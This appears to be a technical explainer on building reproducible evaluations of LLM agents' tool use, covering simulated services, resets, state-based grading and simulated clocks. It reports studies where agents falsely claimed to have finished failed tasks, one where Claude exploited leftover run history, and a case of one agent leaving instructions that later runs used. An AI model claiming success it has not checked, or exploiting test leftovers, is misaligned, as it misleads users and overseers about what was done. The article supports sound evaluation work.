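# Reproducible evaluation of LLM agents' tool use with simulated time and verifiable state

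## Agents, APIs and what it takes to repeat a test

A large language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to change flight bookings, issue refunds and update project trackers. Most of this work goes through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send requests to another. To test an agent, someone gives it a task and judges whether it did the job. The test counts as a measurement only if other people can repeat it and get about the same result. Making a test repeatable takes a surprising amount of engineering, because the services, the model and the grading method can all change between attempts.

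### Tool calls, requests and state

The harness is the software around the model. It sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, each with a name and a set of arguments. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the model's next input, and keeps a transcript of everything. A run is one attempt at one task, from a fresh start to a verdict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

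Many harnesses now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A sample call in the July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses the method "tools/call" to call a tool named "search" with one argument, the query "otters".

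A tool usually relies on a web service, which the harness or the tool's own code calls over HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP request has a method, a target and often a body. The GET method retrieves information and should change nothing. POST sends the service data to process, such as the details of a new payment. The response has a body and a three-digit status code. Four of these codes are very common in agent tests. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke) defines three of them, and *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) added the fourth, 429.

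- 200: the request succeeded.
- 401: the request lacked valid credentials, so the service did not apply it.
- 429: the client sent too many requests in a given time. The response may say how long to wait.
- 503: the service cannot handle the request for now, because of overload or maintenance.

A status code describes one request. Whether the task as a whole is done depends on the state, meaning all the records that the services hold at a given moment: orders, charges, messages, files. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark built on copies of office software such as Slack and Google Calendar, put the relation in one line. An API is a function that takes a request *r* and the current state *S*, and gives back a new state *S′* and an output *O*:

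*f*(*r*, *S*) = (*S′*, *O*)

The agent sees only the requests it sends and the outputs it gets back, so it can learn about *S′* only by making another request. A grader, which is the program, person or model that decides whether the run passed, may have better access to *S′*. In the standard example, from Anthropic's guide, an agent can end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

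### One charge and one link

A small invented task serves as the example throughout. The agent must charge a customer $40 exactly once, then save a receipt link to a support ticket. The payment service signs the link by adding a code computed with a secret key, so any alteration can be detected. The link expires 100 seconds after the service issues it. The following run goes wrong.

| Tool call | Response | State afterwards |
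|---|---|---|
| POST a $40 charge for the customer | 200, with a charge number | One charge of $40 |
| POST a request for that charge's receipt link | 200, with a link valid from 12:00:00 to 12:01:40 | One charge, one link issued |
| POST the link to the ticket | 202 | One charge, one link issued, nothing on the ticket |

The agent then reports, "All done! I charged the customer $40 and saved the receipt link to the ticket." Every response was in the 200s, the range for success, but the ticket is empty. Code 202 means "accepted", and under the HTTP standard such a request "might or might not eventually be acted upon". Here the ticket service queued the note, and a later step found the ticket locked and dropped the note. A single GET of the ticket before the agent signed off would have shown that the note was missing.

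Runs like this are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls the pattern false success and looked for it in 9,876 published runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36% ended with the agent claiming an action that had not happened. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom, where a simulated user can check the system independently. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, so the shares are approximate, though human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. In AppWorld, a suite of tasks in personal apps, some agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so their claims don't have to be inferred from wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 were marked "success". Those runs came from models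 of the GPT-4o generation.

Later agents still claim to have completed tasks they failed, at least in harder settings. *RUIBench* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on robot tasks, and 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed episodes, respectively, ended in a claim of completion. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again. A fresh model that saw only the final frames recognized 70.2% and 80.9% of them as false, so the evidence was usually available to the agent. Telling the agent which individual actions had failed lowered the share of failed episodes that ended in a claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%. The sample was small (30 tasks), but the result matters for grading by status codes, since a status code is also feedback on a single action.

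*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) went further and tampered with the feedback itself. In one trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged 200 response and declared the run finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents ended nearly every tampered run by declaring completion, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Because the tasks were designed to make agents err, these figures are weak evidence of how often agents fail at ordinary work. They do suggest that an agent's declaration of completion is little evidence of success when the feedback is unreliable.

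### What changes between two runs

Suppose an agent passes a test of the $40 task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday. The difference may come from the world, the model or the grader.

The world is everything the agent acts on. Live services change their data and their rules. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites BrowseComp, a web research test that depends on live search. When other researchers froze the web content for a successor version, they found that a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Data left over from earlier runs can also skew results. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from previous runs. Time is a less obvious part of the world. If the model's servers are busy and each step takes two minutes,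 a receipt link can expire before the agent saves it, and the run fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's choices.

Here we treat the harness as part of the world, because it too is ordinary software that a tester can keep fixed. If it isn't kept fixed, it has a large effect on results. Zhu and colleagues describe a model that emits a tool call with one stray comma. A strict harness records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call and continues. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* adds that tuning the harness to each model makes direct comparison between models difficult. Keeping the test machines working is also hard, and OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks.

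A model's output varies because it usually picks each word at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Agents are more vulnerable to this than chatbots because one different word early on can lead to a different tool call, which can return a different result and change the rest of the run.

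A model used as a grader can give the same run different scores. A program is consistent, but two programs can follow different conventions, and a single bad convention can outweigh every other influence on the score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

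That case shows why *deterministic* and *reproducible* need separate definitions. A process is deterministic if the same inputs give the same output every time. A result is reproducible if other people who repeat the test get the same result within a stated error. The faulty grader was deterministic, and it was wrong in the same way on every run. A test of a random model can still be reproducible. If one laboratory reports a pass rate of 62%, plus or minus four points, and another gets 60%, the second has reproduced the result even though no two transcripts match.

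A benchmark can make its environment repeatable by replacing live services with simulated ones, resetting them before each run and controlling the clock. It can make grading repeatable by using a program. It generally cannot make the model's behavior repeatable, especially if the model runs on a company's servers, so it has to measure the variation by running each task several times and reporting, for instance, how often all the attempts pass (written pass^k). Even a repeatable environment does not guarantee identical runs. The function *f* returns the same output for the same request in the same state, but if an agent's second request differs from the one it sent in an earlier run, it will see different outputs from then on.

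Zhu and colleagues accept that a frozen world is less like real use. They compare it to a written examination, which cannot cover every situation on the job but makes it possible to compare candidates. That seems right for comparing models, but it is less reassuring to a company that wants to know how an agent will cope with the company's own untidy systems.

### From matching calls to inspecting state

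The easiest way to grade a tool call is to compare its name and arguments with those of the call the test's author expected. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) made this approach familiar. The comparison requires no working service, and when a call fails, it shows which argument was wrong. API-Bank and ToolTalk, both from 2023, go further by using whole dialogues and tools that change records. But in *TOOLSANDBOX*, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025) note that these tests replay a dialogue fixed in advance. The agent continues from the scripted history at each turn, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later turns.

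Matching stopped working as tasks grew longer, because longer tasks can be done correctly in many ways. For example, an agent can fail the match by looking up the ticket before charging the customer, even though that order is also correct. Anthropic found checks on the exact order of calls too rigid because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated. Pysklo and colleagues add that a matching sequence does not guarantee that the intended change took place.

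ToolEval let the agent choose its own route over several rounds, then had a language model read the transcript and decide whether the run passed. This solved the problem of alternative routes, but Lu and colleagues question how reliable and interpretable such verdicts are, and Pysklo and colleagues warn that model judges can favour style over correctness. Another problem is that much of the transcript is the agent's own account of what it did.

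So the next benchmarks checked the records. τ-bench, from 2024, compares the database at the end of a run with the required one, and AppWorld runs test programs on its database. (Lu and colleagues instead describe τ-bench as requiring a single fixed sequence of actions, but Pysklo and colleagues describe a comparison of states, as does Advani, who worked with graded runs from its successor.) *TOOLSANDBOX* kept part of the older method. It defines "milestones", events that must happen at some point in a run, and "minefields", events that must not. In one task the user asks for a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent must switch the service on and look up the contact, in either order, before it sends the message, and the message must then appear in the database. *Agent-Diff* compares all the records before and after the run, so it also catches changes that nobody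 asked for.

The three methods give different results on the $40 task. In the table below, the middle column is for the failed run described earlier, and the right-hand column is for a correct run in which the agent first looked up the ticket.

| Method | Failed run, empty ticket | Correct run, unexpected order |
|---|---|---|
| Match the expected calls | Passes, since all three calls were right | Fails |
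| Judge the transcript | May pass, depending on what the judge makes of the 202 | Should pass |
| Inspect the final state | Fails | Passes |

These steps follow a logical order more than a historical one. The comparison table in *Agent-Diff* lists MCP-RADAR as a call-matching benchmark and MCP-Bench as one with a model judge, and both use a protocol that appeared only in 2024. Older methods remain in use partly because they suit some purposes. Zhu and colleagues allow a test to check a final answer, an expected series of calls or a final state, depending on whether the task is about the output, the procedure or the effect. Another reason is that inspecting state requires services whose records a program can read in full and restore exactly. Companies seldom give outsiders that kind of access to a live payment system or ticket desk.

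## Building a simulated service that resets exactly

A simulated service is a program that imitates an API for testing and can return to a fixed starting state. Restoring its records is easier than making it behave the same way after each reset, because software depends on more than its records and the requests it receives. A payment service, for example, also reads the clock, draws random numbers and waits on other programs, and any of these can change what the agent sees.

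### The transition rule

Pysklo and colleagues treat an API as a function of the request and the current state. To hold a service fixed, a tester also has to account for the time *t* and a random seed *z*. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The rule becomes:

(*S′*, *O*) = *f*(*S*, *r*, *t*, *z*)

Suppose the service's response and next state depend only on its current state, the seed, the agent's request and when the agent sends it. If two runs begin with the same state and seed, and the agent sends the same first request at the same time in both, it gets the same response and the service moves to the same next state. The same holds for every later request, as long as the requests and their times keep matching. So if the two runs diverge, the first difference must be in what the agent sent or when it sent it.

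Real programs have other inputs, which we can call leaks. Six are common.

| Leak | What it could do to the $40 task | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | The charge has a new number in every run | Generate identifiers from the seed |
| Unordered lists | A search returns two customers named Chen, in either order | Sort every list by a fixed key |
| The real date | The link's expiry time depends on the day of the test | Read the time from a simulated clock |
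| Shared sessions | The ticket already holds a link from an earlier run | Give each run its own isolated session |
| Network delays | The note reaches the ticket before grading in one run and after it in another | Finish or cancel pending work before grading |
| Live data | The receipt uses today's exchange rate | Serve a stored copy |

If every part of the service draws from one seeded random number generator, an extra lookup by the agent can use up a number and change the next charge's identifier. It is more reliable to compute each identifier from the seed, the type of record and a running count, so that the first charge gets the same identifier in every run with the same seed, whatever the agent did earlier. *Agent-Diff* instead has the grader ignore automatically generated identifiers and timestamps. This keeps the verdict consistent, but the agent may still read a different identifier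 in each run, which can change what it does next.

### Keeping runs apart

Shared sessions and delays are hardest to fix when they occur together. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) isolated the problem in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* by replaying fixed tool calls against a small local service, without a model. Run A sent a request to write a value and ended as soon as the service acknowledged the request. The write took effect 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. Run B then began with fresh task data but used the same service.

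A's write changed B's score in all 150 of the 200 pairs that had a delay. In the 50 with no delay, B's own setup overwrote the value. When each run stored its values under separate names, no pair was affected. A verified reset, in which the tester waited for A's write to finish, restored B's starting value and checked it, worked equally well. The wait is essential because a late write can undo an earlier reset. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so their counts show how the leak works but don't measure how common it is. They also cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute of a leak outside the laboratory, in which one agent left behind instructions and artifacts that later runs found and used.

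Delayed writes can also affect the grade of the run that issued them. In the same experiment, grading as soon as run A stopped counted none of the 150 delayed writes as successes, while waiting before grading counted all of them. The 202 response in the $40 example creates the same uncertainty. If the ticket had been unlocked, a grader that checked immediately would have failed a run that was about to succeed.

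The simplest solution is to have every tool call finish its work before it returns. τ-bench and TOOLSANDBOX do this, since their tools are ordinary Python functions. As a result, they can't test whether an agent correctly handles an HTTP 202 response, which means a request has been accepted but not yet completed. A service that needs delayed effects can schedule them on the simulated clock instead, and the harness can run all the queued effects before grading.

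Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public descriptions of ten benchmarks and found that eight stated clearly what they reset or deliberately kept. None fully explained what happens to unfinished operations, although the question doesn't arise for τ-bench and *TOOLSANDBOX*. Only one person coded the documents, and private implementations may be better than their public descriptions suggest.

The reset itself also needs testing. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds each environment twice from a clean state and compares snapshots of the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email before accepting a task. The software for *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of how well models diagnose agents' failures, stores each starting state's hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data changes. It does not score a task if the current program no longer produces a state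 with that hash. This catches simulator updates that would otherwise change old tasks without anyone noticing.

Real-time limits can also make results harder to reproduce. *Agent-Diff* ends a run after 40 turns or eight minutes of real time, so a busy model server could turn a pass into a failure. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with imitations of 35 services, caps each attempt at 320 model calls, a limit that doesn't depend on server speed. If a provider failure interrupts an attempt, that attempt is rerun rather than scored.

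### Live services and recorded responses

A tester can use the real service instead of building a simulated one, and this needn't cost much. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of errors in commercial data APIs, cost under $8 in total, partly because different models often sent identical requests and the researchers could reuse the answers. The 815 tool calls in its agent experiments corresponded to 44 distinct API calls.

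Tasks that change data take more work to test than tasks that only read it. Yang and colleagues point out that the tester must create accounts, permissions and linked records across several services, then restore them all for every run. Account verification and anti-abuse controls can block the automation. For the $40 task, the tester would also need a real card or the payment company's test mode, if it has one.

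Live services also fail in ways that look like the agent's fault. When requests came too fast, one vendor in *SilentProbe* returned a bare code 400, the general code for a bad request, instead of 429. A tester relying on that code would have blamed the request itself. The researchers spaced their requests four seconds apart and repeated every one that returned a 4xx error, reasoning that a genuine rejection would recur.

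Over longer periods, services disappear or change. ToolBench, an early benchmark, drew on 16,464 live APIs. Yang and colleagues report that a later scan got successful responses from only 44.4% of them, though some failures came from authorization problems or errors in the local documentation.

*STAGE-Claw* takes a middle approach by running real calendar, mail and notes applications on a machine that the tester can rebuild. Liang and colleagues had to run the tasks one at a time to keep them from interfering with each other. Each accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to construct, and each run cost between $0.17 and $6.55 in model fees.

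Recording a live service is another way to avoid writing an imitation of it. The tester sends requests to the service once, stores the responses and replays them later. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, a network wrapper looks up each response by tool, provider and request. In replay mode, it returns the code REPLAY_MISS if it has no recorded response for that request.

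Misses are common because agents phrase requests in many ways. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026), which produces training data from real APIs, returns the stored response for an exact match and an error for a request unlike anything in the store. For anything in between, a language model receives the most similar recordings and either returns one unchanged or writes a new response based on them. In evaluation, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte copies of real ones.

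A deeper weakness of recordings is that a store indexed by request leaves out the state *S*, which the transition rule uses to determine the response. Suppose the agent lists a customer's charges, makes a $40 charge and lists the charges again. The two list requests are identical, so a simple replay returns the same list both times, without the new charge. Recordings therefore work well for searches and lookups but badly for the $40 task.

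### Coded imitations

A coded imitation keeps its own records and changes them when a request arrives, so the second list would include the charge. Building one can take a lot of code. Trivedi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the engine behind AppWorld, which imitates nine apps with 457 functions, took about 60,000 lines, and that the tasks and their tests took another 40,000. The services in *MultiVerse* have 809 tools and 33,000 unit tests, which are automatic checks on individual pieces of code, but they still cover only part of what the real services do. Its version of Google Docs supports 5 of the 40 types of request in that service's main editing function.

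*Agent-Diff*, a good example of the whole design, imitates Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar. Pysklo and colleagues aim for a replica *f̂* that matches the real service *f* on the requests *r* that the tasks use, so that *f̂*(*r*, *S*) = *f*(*r*, *S*) in every state *S*. They accept that it cannot match *f* on every possible request. They argue that this narrower goal is feasible because companies publish what is needed: the types of record, the effect of each operation, the format of responses and most error codes.

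The agent writes short Bash scripts that call the services over HTTP, rather than choosing from a list of tools. When a script sends a message to Slack's real address, the harness intercepts the request and redirects it to the replica, with a label that identifies the run. The replica then opens the part of a PostgreSQL database that belongs to that run alone, so many runs can share one database server without access to each other's records. The harness creates each run's part beforehand by copying a template, saves copies of every table before and after the agent acts, and deletes everything after grading.

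The 224 tasks need 1 to 24 API calls each, with an average of 5.3. For each task, a program drew a number of calls and a random set of API operations. Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a request that would require those operations, along with the changes the grader should check for and, in many cases, the starting records. Human reviewers removed tasks that couldn't be done and made some others harder by deleting identifiers from the request or adding similar records as distractions. In one Box task, the agent must find two copies of a text file on Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other.

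The researchers ran nine models from 2025 three times per task under each condition. Without API documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed the most runs (76%) and Llama 4 Scout the fewest (29%). They scored 88.1 and 38.0 on a second measure, which gives partial credit for each required change but no credit if the agent changed anything else. Adding the relevant service's documentation raised the pass rate by 7 points on average, but raised the partial-credit score by only 2.4 points, an increase the researchers did not consider reliable.

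A realistic replica of a famous service can test a model's recall as much as its ability to work with an unfamiliar tool. In July 2025, Box added API operations for organizing content into shared "hubs", too late for most of the models to have learned about them in training. Documentation raised the partial-credit score by 19.0 points on the 13 tasks that used these operations, but by only 3.4 points on the other 35 Box tasks, apparently because the models already knew the older parts of the API. A tester who wants to measure how well models work with unfamiliar tools should therefore include new or invented operations.

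The effort needed to code a simulated service may fall quickly. In *MultiVerse*, engineers worked with coding agents, and *AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) generated 4,783 working environments from descriptions of business scenarios. After training on records of that process, an open model built a working environment for 83.3% of new scenarios, up from 3.3%. Those environments represent plausible businesses, so nobody has to check them against a particular company's API, but a replica of Slack still needs that check.

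### Responses invented by a language model

The quickest way to imitate an API is to give its documentation to a language model and ask for a plausible response to each request. This needs almost no code and works for thousands of APIs. For *StableToolBench* (2024), a more stable successor to ToolBench, three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs. They could not reliably tell which were real and, if anything, rated the simulated ones slightly more realistic.

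Plausibility is a low standard for a test, since a made-up charge number looks as plausible as the right one. *SynthTools* (2025) reports a stricter comparison with coded tools, in which a model gave the correct response to 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's login before or after validating the arguments. At that accuracy, about 94% per call, a run of ten calls would be error-free only about 53% of the time if errors were independent. The real figure may be higher, because the researchers deliberately included calls that should fail.

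Random variation is easier to deal with. *SEAL* (2024), another test of API use, stores every response that its GPT-4 simulator invents, so a repeated request gets the same answer. Like recordings, though, the stored responses don't reflect changes in state unless the store also takes account of earlier calls.

### What an imitation leaves out

The main objection to a coded simulation is that it can fail only in the ways its programmers thought of. *MultiVerse* does not reproduce the outages, exceeded quotas and broken connections of live services. Yang and colleagues had a component that injected random errors, but they removed it from the evaluation, partly because it would have added noise to the scores.

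Such omissions can hide large losses in accuracy. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 short tasks. Each kind came from a reported bug in agent software or a peer-reviewed study. Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Errors on the first tool call, such as a timeout or a 429, lowered it by roughly 30%, and misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by roughly 40%. Most of the 21 models tested were small, so current leading models could lose much less.

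One reply is that live services are also a poor way to test failures. An outage may not happen on the day of the test, and if it does, the next agent won't face the same one. A simulator can produce a rare failure on demand and give it to every agent at the same step. Zhou and colleagues also weaken the objection by taking their list of failures from bug reports instead of imagining them, although the list still leaves out failures that nobody has reported.

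Pysklo and colleagues reply that a replica only has to be right for the requests that the tasks use. This works for the reference solution, but a struggling agent sends requests that no one planned for, and its chance of recovery depends on the error message it gets back. Pysklo and colleagues did use a model to probe the real APIs with missing fields and invalid values, and copied the undocumented errors it found. But their main check compared the structure of responses (field names, data types, page format and status codes), so a replica that returned the right fields with the wrong values could pass. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on personal apps, replayed recorded inputs and had a model judge whether the real and simulated tools both succeeded or both failed. It did not rely on success flags, because a real server can mark a response as successful and still put an error code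 inside it.

The most direct way to test a simulation's realism is to run the same agents in it and on the real service. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for two research tasks, first on the live web and then on stored copies of the relevant pages. The figures are task-completion scores in percent.

| Test | Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 |
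| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6 | 68.3 |

Every score was higher on stored pages than on the live web, where some pages had vanished, some sites blocked automated visitors, and advertisements used up the models' reading budget. But the stored pages were reference sources that people had checked by hand, which also made answers easier to find, so the researchers warn against attributing the gap to the web's instability. The better model stayed ahead in both tests, though its lead shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5 in one and grew from 4.3 to 35.0 in the other. With only two pairs of models, this is weak evidence that a simulation ranks models correctly, and the large changes in the lead are a good reason not to trust the size of the gaps it measures.

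Invented API responses can also make agents look worse. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), agents scored much lower when GPT-4o improvised the responses than when they used the real APIs. With a model trained specifically to imitate APIs, they scored close to what they did with the real ones.

Both comparisons concern services that mostly return information. For coded imitations that keep records, the evidence covers only individual calls. Yang and colleagues matched their simulated Google Calendar to recordings from live accounts but did not compare their other 34 services end to end with the originals, and Pysklo and colleagues report no scores from live accounts. No one has yet measured how well an agent's score on a replica of Slack predicts its success on Slack itself.

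## Simulated clocks

If a simulated service reads the computer's clock, a slow model or a busy server can make the receipt link expire even when the agent chooses all the right calls. Delays can be long even when the model itself is fast. *LongBusBench* (2026), which tests agents that control bus services, normally pauses its simulation while the model works, but in one experiment it let the simulation keep running, with each real second counting as one simulated second. The median delay per call was around 50 seconds, and one call in ten took more than two and a half minutes. The server's median response time was only 8 to 12 seconds, but the delays also included queueing at a shared gateway.

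This had little effect on the buses, because decisions took effect only at five-minute steps. Waiting times under the best controller rose by 3%, which may have been chance, and the controllers kept the same ranking. On the $40 task, though, one in ten calls would take longer than the link's entire 100 seconds.

The remedy is a simulated clock, a time value that the test controls and every service reads instead of the computer's clock. The real clock can still affect a run through time limits like the one in *Agent-Diff*. For example, *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) times its expiring links on a simulated clock but ends each run after 600 real seconds.

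### The event queue

Some state changes happen after the call that caused them or independently of the agent, such as a link expiring, a delayed write taking effect, or a colleague replying to a message. The simulator keeps these future events in a queue, each with its due time, and processes them as follows.

1. Find the event with the earliest due time.
2. Set the clock to that time.
3. Apply the event to the state, and add any new events it causes to the queue.
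4. Repeat until the queue is empty or the run ends.

The agent's calls join the same queue. The harness gives each call an arrival time and applies every event due before then, so services are up to date when they answer the agent. If two events are due at the same moment, a fixed rule must set their order, or it could vary between runs. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a system for running long tests, breaks such ties by the identifier of the event's source. The general technique, discrete-event simulation, is much older than language-model agents.

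This example starts when the agent in the $40 task has its link. Suppose each model reply takes 30 simulated seconds, the ticket service writes notes five seconds after accepting them, and a colleague has the ticket locked from 12:00:20 to 12:01:10.

| Clock | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The payment service issues the link | Expiry joins the queue, due at 12:01:40 |
| 12:00:20 | The colleague starts editing | The ticket locks |
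| 12:00:30 | The agent posts the link | The service returns 202; the write joins the queue, due at 12:00:35 |
| 12:00:35 | The write falls due | The ticket is locked, so the service drops the note |
| 12:01:00 | The agent reads the ticket | It finds no note |
| 12:01:10 | The colleague finishes | The ticket unlocks |
| 12:01:30 | The agent posts the link again | The service returns 202; the write joins the queue, due at 12:01:35 |
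| 12:01:35 | The write falls due | The ticket now holds the link |
| 12:01:40 | The link expires | It is already on the ticket |

The clock skips from one row's time to the next, so nothing has to wait for the seconds in between. A ten-minute outage of the model's server after the first row would not change the table.

The queue orders events, but the arrival times of the agent's calls must come from elsewhere. There are five common ways to set them, and they give the agent very different amounts of time. The table compares two models, one that takes 8 real seconds per turn and one that takes 40. A turn is one model reply, which may contain several tool calls.

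| Clock | What moves it | Turns in 100 seconds, fast model | Turns in 100 seconds, slow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen date | Nothing | No limit | No limit |
| Moved by calls | A set price for each call, or an explicit wait | Depends on the calls | Depends on the calls |
| Fixed cost per turn | 30 simulated seconds for each turn | 3 | 3 |
| Generation time | The time the model takes to reply | 12 | 2 |
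| Hybrid | Real time while the agent is busy, jumps while it is idle | 12 | 2 |

### A frozen date

With the simplest clock, every service always reports the same date and time, so "next Tuesday" means the same day whenever someone runs the test. This is enough for tasks that don't depend on the passage of time, and many tests use a fixed clock or none. In their paper on *CoworkerBench*, a simulated workplace, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) compared 16 benchmarks and found that several, including AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, have no model of time.

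With a frozen clock, the receipt link never expires, and a script that waits for a later time will wait forever. The five-second write never falls due either, unless the harness applies it before grading. Every record an agent creates has the same timestamp, so a request for "the latest charge" may be ambiguous.

Meta's *ARE* (2025), a platform for building simulated environments, raises a broader objection to environments that are paused while the agent works, such as τ-bench and SWE-bench. No message can arrive partway through a task, so these benchmarks can't test whether the agent would notice one and change its plan.

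A partial solution is to move the date forward in large steps, such as a day, although this is too coarse for a link that lasts 100 seconds. In *ClawMark* (2026), a benchmark of office work, each task covers two to six working days, and the researchers change the simulated environment only between days. The agent's morning message mentions only some of the changes. In one insurance task, a table of rates changes overnight without notice. In the three-day tasks, six of the seven models tested scored lower on the second day than on the first. This fits the researchers' view that agents struggle to adapt to changes, although the second day's work may also have been harder.

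Even a constant simulated time has to reach every program that the agent can consult. MetaClaw, a benchmark that covers 30 working days, originally simulated time only by writing dates into the prompts, so an agent that checked the system date would have got the real one. Jung and colleagues fixed this with libfaketime, which intercepts programs' requests for the system time and returns the simulated time. The agent's command line, scheduled jobs and memory timestamps then all agreed. However, libfaketime replaces functions in a shared system library, so a program with its own built-in copy of those functions would still get the real time.

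### A clock moved by calls

The next step is to give each action a duration. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early example, put agents in charge of a simulated vending-machine business with $500 in the bank and a daily fee of $2. Each tool call moved the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. The agent could also call `wait_for_next_day`. Suppliers answered emails when a new day began, and goods arrived a few days after the agent ordered them.

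These delays exposed errors that could not occur under a frozen date. In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It failed to stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and eventually declared the business closed. When the fees continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) uses a more detailed list of action durations. The agent has 600 minutes each day, from 08:00 to 18:00. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes and opening a store takes 60. When the day is over, or the agent ends it early, the simulator runs a fixed sequence that includes charging costs, creating orders from the previous day's demand and delivering stock.

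Under this design, the speed of the model and its server doesn't affect the clock, so two agents that make the same calls in the same order see the same times. The weakness is that the call durations are invented, and agents can gain by adapting to them. In *E-Commerce Bench*, sending a message takes 30 simulated minutes whether it goes to one supplier or ten, so an agent that writes to suppliers one at a time wastes most of its day. Lookups take time too. If every call in the $40 task took 20 seconds, reading the ticket to confirm that the note was there would use up a fifth of the link's lifetime. That may be realistic, but it discourages the one call that would have exposed the false report of success.

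Thinking, meanwhile, is free. An agent can reason for as long as it likes between calls without the clock moving.

A limit on the number of calls also makes agents' final results harder to compare. Backlund and Petersson stopped each run after 2,000 messages, so agents that made fewer calls per day covered more simulated days. o3-mini covered the most, at 222 days. The final net worth figures therefore come from businesses of different ages, some of which had paid the daily fee for much longer.

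*ARE* has one tool that waits for a set time and another that waits until the next notification. An agent that expects a reply but has only the first tool must guess when to check for it. Barres and colleagues normally provide the second kind because they don't want to measure how patiently an agent checks its mail, but they can withhold it when a task is meant to test that.

### A fixed cost per model turn

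*CoworkerBench* simulates a working day in an organization where other language models play the agent's colleagues, and work arrives by mail, chat and calendar. Each agent turn, including any thinking, advances the clock by 30 simulated seconds, regardless of the model or the number of tool calls. If the agent chooses to wait, the clock also advances by the length of the wait. The colleagues' turns take no simulated time, and the harness completes any that are due before it answers the agent.

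The agent's calls therefore determine when each scripted event happens, whether a run takes 20 real minutes or two hours. Runs with the same calls may still differ in what the colleagues say, because language models write most of their words.

Thinking takes up little of the simulated working day, which has a median length of eight hours. A run can have at most 200 turns, which add up to 100 simulated minutes, so most of the day passes because the agent decides to wait. Barres and colleagues therefore attribute a missed deadline more to poor ordering or judgment than to slowness. For example, an agent has planned badly if it requests approval at 16:00 and needs the answer by 16:05, because its colleagues take a median of 12 minutes to notice their mail.

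On the $40 task, every model gets three turns after the link is issued. In the event table above, the agent used them to post the link, check the ticket and post the link again. The number of turns depends on the constant chosen for seconds per turn, so two laboratories that use different constants are in effect setting different tasks. At 10 seconds per turn the agent would have ten turns, and at 60 seconds only one, which would not have been enough.

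With a flat rate, the clock also advances by the same 30 seconds whether a model reasons for ten minutes and then makes six calls in one turn or makes a single quick call. This favors agents that plan at length and bundle their calls. Bundling doesn't always help, because an agent that posted the link and read the ticket in the same turn would read it before the five-second write took place, and would learn nothing.

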